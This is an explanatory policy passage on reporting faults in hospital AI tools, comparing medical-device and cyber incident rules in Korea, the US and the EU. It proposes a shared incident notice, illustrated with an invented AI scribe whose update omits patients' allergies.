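Jung and Son's comparison of Korea, the United States and the European Union explains why an AI fault can go unnoticed even when device regulators and cybersecurity agencies both run their reporting systems well. The regulators mostly receive reports of harm, while software flaws and data breaches go to the cybersecurity agencies.

Jurisdictions differ on which cyber incidents involving medical devices must be reported, and to whom. Korea requires manufacturers to report hacking and other "electronic intrusion" into digital medical devices to its device regulator, health care providers and users. Reports of intrusions that begin outside the device go to a separate internet security agency. The United States has no reporting requirement specifically for cyber incidents in medical devices. In the EU, such an incident is reported to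 the device regulator only if it qualifies as a serious incident, while a separate network security law covers hospitals and other essential services.

A 2022 American law would create a broader duty for organisations in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the final rule was still waiting for White House approval in November 2026, according to MeriTalk. The rule concerns cyber incidents, so it would not cover a faulty update to an AI scribe.

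Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. In June 2019, the FDA and the manufacturer Medtronic warned that someone nearby could wirelessly change the settings of certain insulin pumps. They knew of no confirmed harm but recommended replacing the pumps. That October, the FDA issued a similar warning about URGENT/11, a group of flaws in communication software used by many devices. In both cases, researchers or companies had found a flaw that experts could describe precisely. An AI scribe that leaves out a quarter of allergies could be just as dangerous, but there is no standard way to describe that failure.

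Near misses can qualify for reporting under EU and US device rules, so the split is a little less clean than Jung and Son suggest. The EU's device law covers incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm, and the FDA makes manufacturers report some malfunctions that have hurt nobody. Jung and Son did not count actual reports, so their study cannot show how many near misses are reported.

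Guidance written for AI also separates security from safety. CISA's playbook for AI security incidents, which grew out of two exercises with more than 150 participants, tells organisations how to share information about attacks and vulnerabilities. Hospitals report incidents mainly because of risks to life or health, but the playbook leaves out safety concerns that involve those risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*.

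Jung and Son propose that hospitals report security events to the national cyber agency and, together with the manufacturer, flag any device behaviour outside the manufacturer's set limits. A hospital committee of clinicians, engineers and security staff would decide what to report. This makes sense for regulated devices, but an AI scribe may have no such limits on file. It would be simpler for the hospital to write one notice and let the recipients decide which of them is responsible.

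### A shared notice for AI incidents

*CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes a checklist in CISA's playbook that covers what happened, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users were affected. A notice for hospitals needs a few more fields, because readers have to decide within minutes whether the same fault could be on their own wards. The notice can still be much shorter than an internal investigation report.

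The table shows such a notice filled in for the invented scribe, here called Scribe X. The hospital first sends the notice on Thursday night, when it knows very little, and updates it after searching its records.

| Field | First notice, Thursday 10.30 p.m. | Updated notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | AI-0143, suspected | AI-0143, confirmed at one hospital |
| Who may see it | Hospitals that use Scribe X, and the vendor | The same |
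| Tool | Scribe X, which drafts notes from recorded consultations | The same |
| Version | 4.2, installed on Monday night | 4.2; version 4.1 does not show the fault |
| Setting | Emergency department | Emergency department and clinics |
| Failure | The draft left out an allergy that the patient mentioned | Drafts often leave out allergies |
| Affected patients | One near miss; about 2,400 notes since the update | 120 of 480 patients who mentioned an allergy; three dangerous prescriptions, one with mild harm |
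| Evidence | The allergy is in the transcript but not in the draft | Omitted in 6 of 20 test notes from version 4.2 and in none of 20 from version 4.1 |
| Interim action | Scribe paused | Vendor restored version 4.1; staff are contacting patients |
| What to do | If you have version 4.2, ask patients about allergies again before prescribing | Go back to 4.1 and search notes since the update |

A second hospital can use the number to add its cases to the same notice. "Setting" is included because a fault may affect only one language, department or template. "Affected patients" separates harm from near misses, much as Duke's dashboards do, so readers can see how bad the fault has been and how many people it could affect.

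The first notice is worth sending before the full search is finished, despite the uncertainty, because the search could easily take two days. The hospital in the invented example produced about 40 notes a day with a missing allergy and one dangerous prescription a day. If the other 19 hospitals with version 4.2 are similar, each working day of delay adds about 760 faulty notes and 19 dangerous prescriptions.

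The notice also has to reach the right people. Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals automatically share selected parts of their inventories, with each hospital choosing what others may see. A notice about Scribe X 4.2 could then go only to the technical owners at the 19 hospitals. Health-ISAC or a similar body could deliver it, and a PSO could receive the full report under its legal protection. The law allows a PSO to pass on a version that does not identify patients, staff or the hospital, and the notice above identifies none of these.

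### Objections from vendors and lawyers

A vendor will probably ask for time to repair the fault before anyone else hears about it. Security researchers routinely grant this, with limits like Carnegie Mellon's 45 days, because publishing a flaw shows attackers where to strike. But nobody can exploit an AI scribe's tendency to omit allergies, and every day of silence exposes more patients. The vendor should get the notice when the hospitals do and be able to attach a reply, but not to hold the notice back. A fault that an attacker could use should go through the normal security route. A hospital whose contract forbids criticising the product may be afraid to send any notice at all.

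A hospital may also wrongly blame a vendor's update for a problem caused by a change to its own note template. Suppose that only 100 of 300 first suspicions are right, and that another hospital tests the same version in each case. If the test confirms 80% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of imaginary ones, it will confirm 80 real faults and ten false ones. The share of wrong accusations would fall from two in three before the test to one in nine among confirmed notices. But 20 real faults would remain unconfirmed, so failure to confirm a fault should not close a case on its own. The status field shows readers how much to trust a notice. Withdrawn notices should stay on record with the reason, so that a cleared vendor can point to them.

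Hospitals fear that a notice will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The privilege that comes with a PSO helps, although a court can still see the patient's record and hear from the pharmacist. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbours, which are legal protections for organisations that share information about AI safety. The best version would protect the sharing but leave the underlying care open to legal challenge. Otherwise, a patient with a severe reaction might lose a claim because the hospital had promptly warned others.

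Legal protection for hospitals that report AI faults may not come soon. In November 2026, according to CNA, a White House task force discussed how to let operators of critical services report cyber vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. Neither idea would clearly protect a hospital that reports an ordinary fault in an AI scribe.

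Incident notices also need to protect patients' identities. If a notice describes "a woman of 82 with a rare muscle disease", a neighbour could work out who she is. If the disease affects one person in 5,000 and the hospital serves 30,000 people, only about six local patients have it, and perhaps one of them is a woman over 80. The notice can leave out her age and diagnosis, because most readers need the software version and a description of the failure far more. If a detail of the illness explains the fault, the hospital can give it privately to the investigators who need it.
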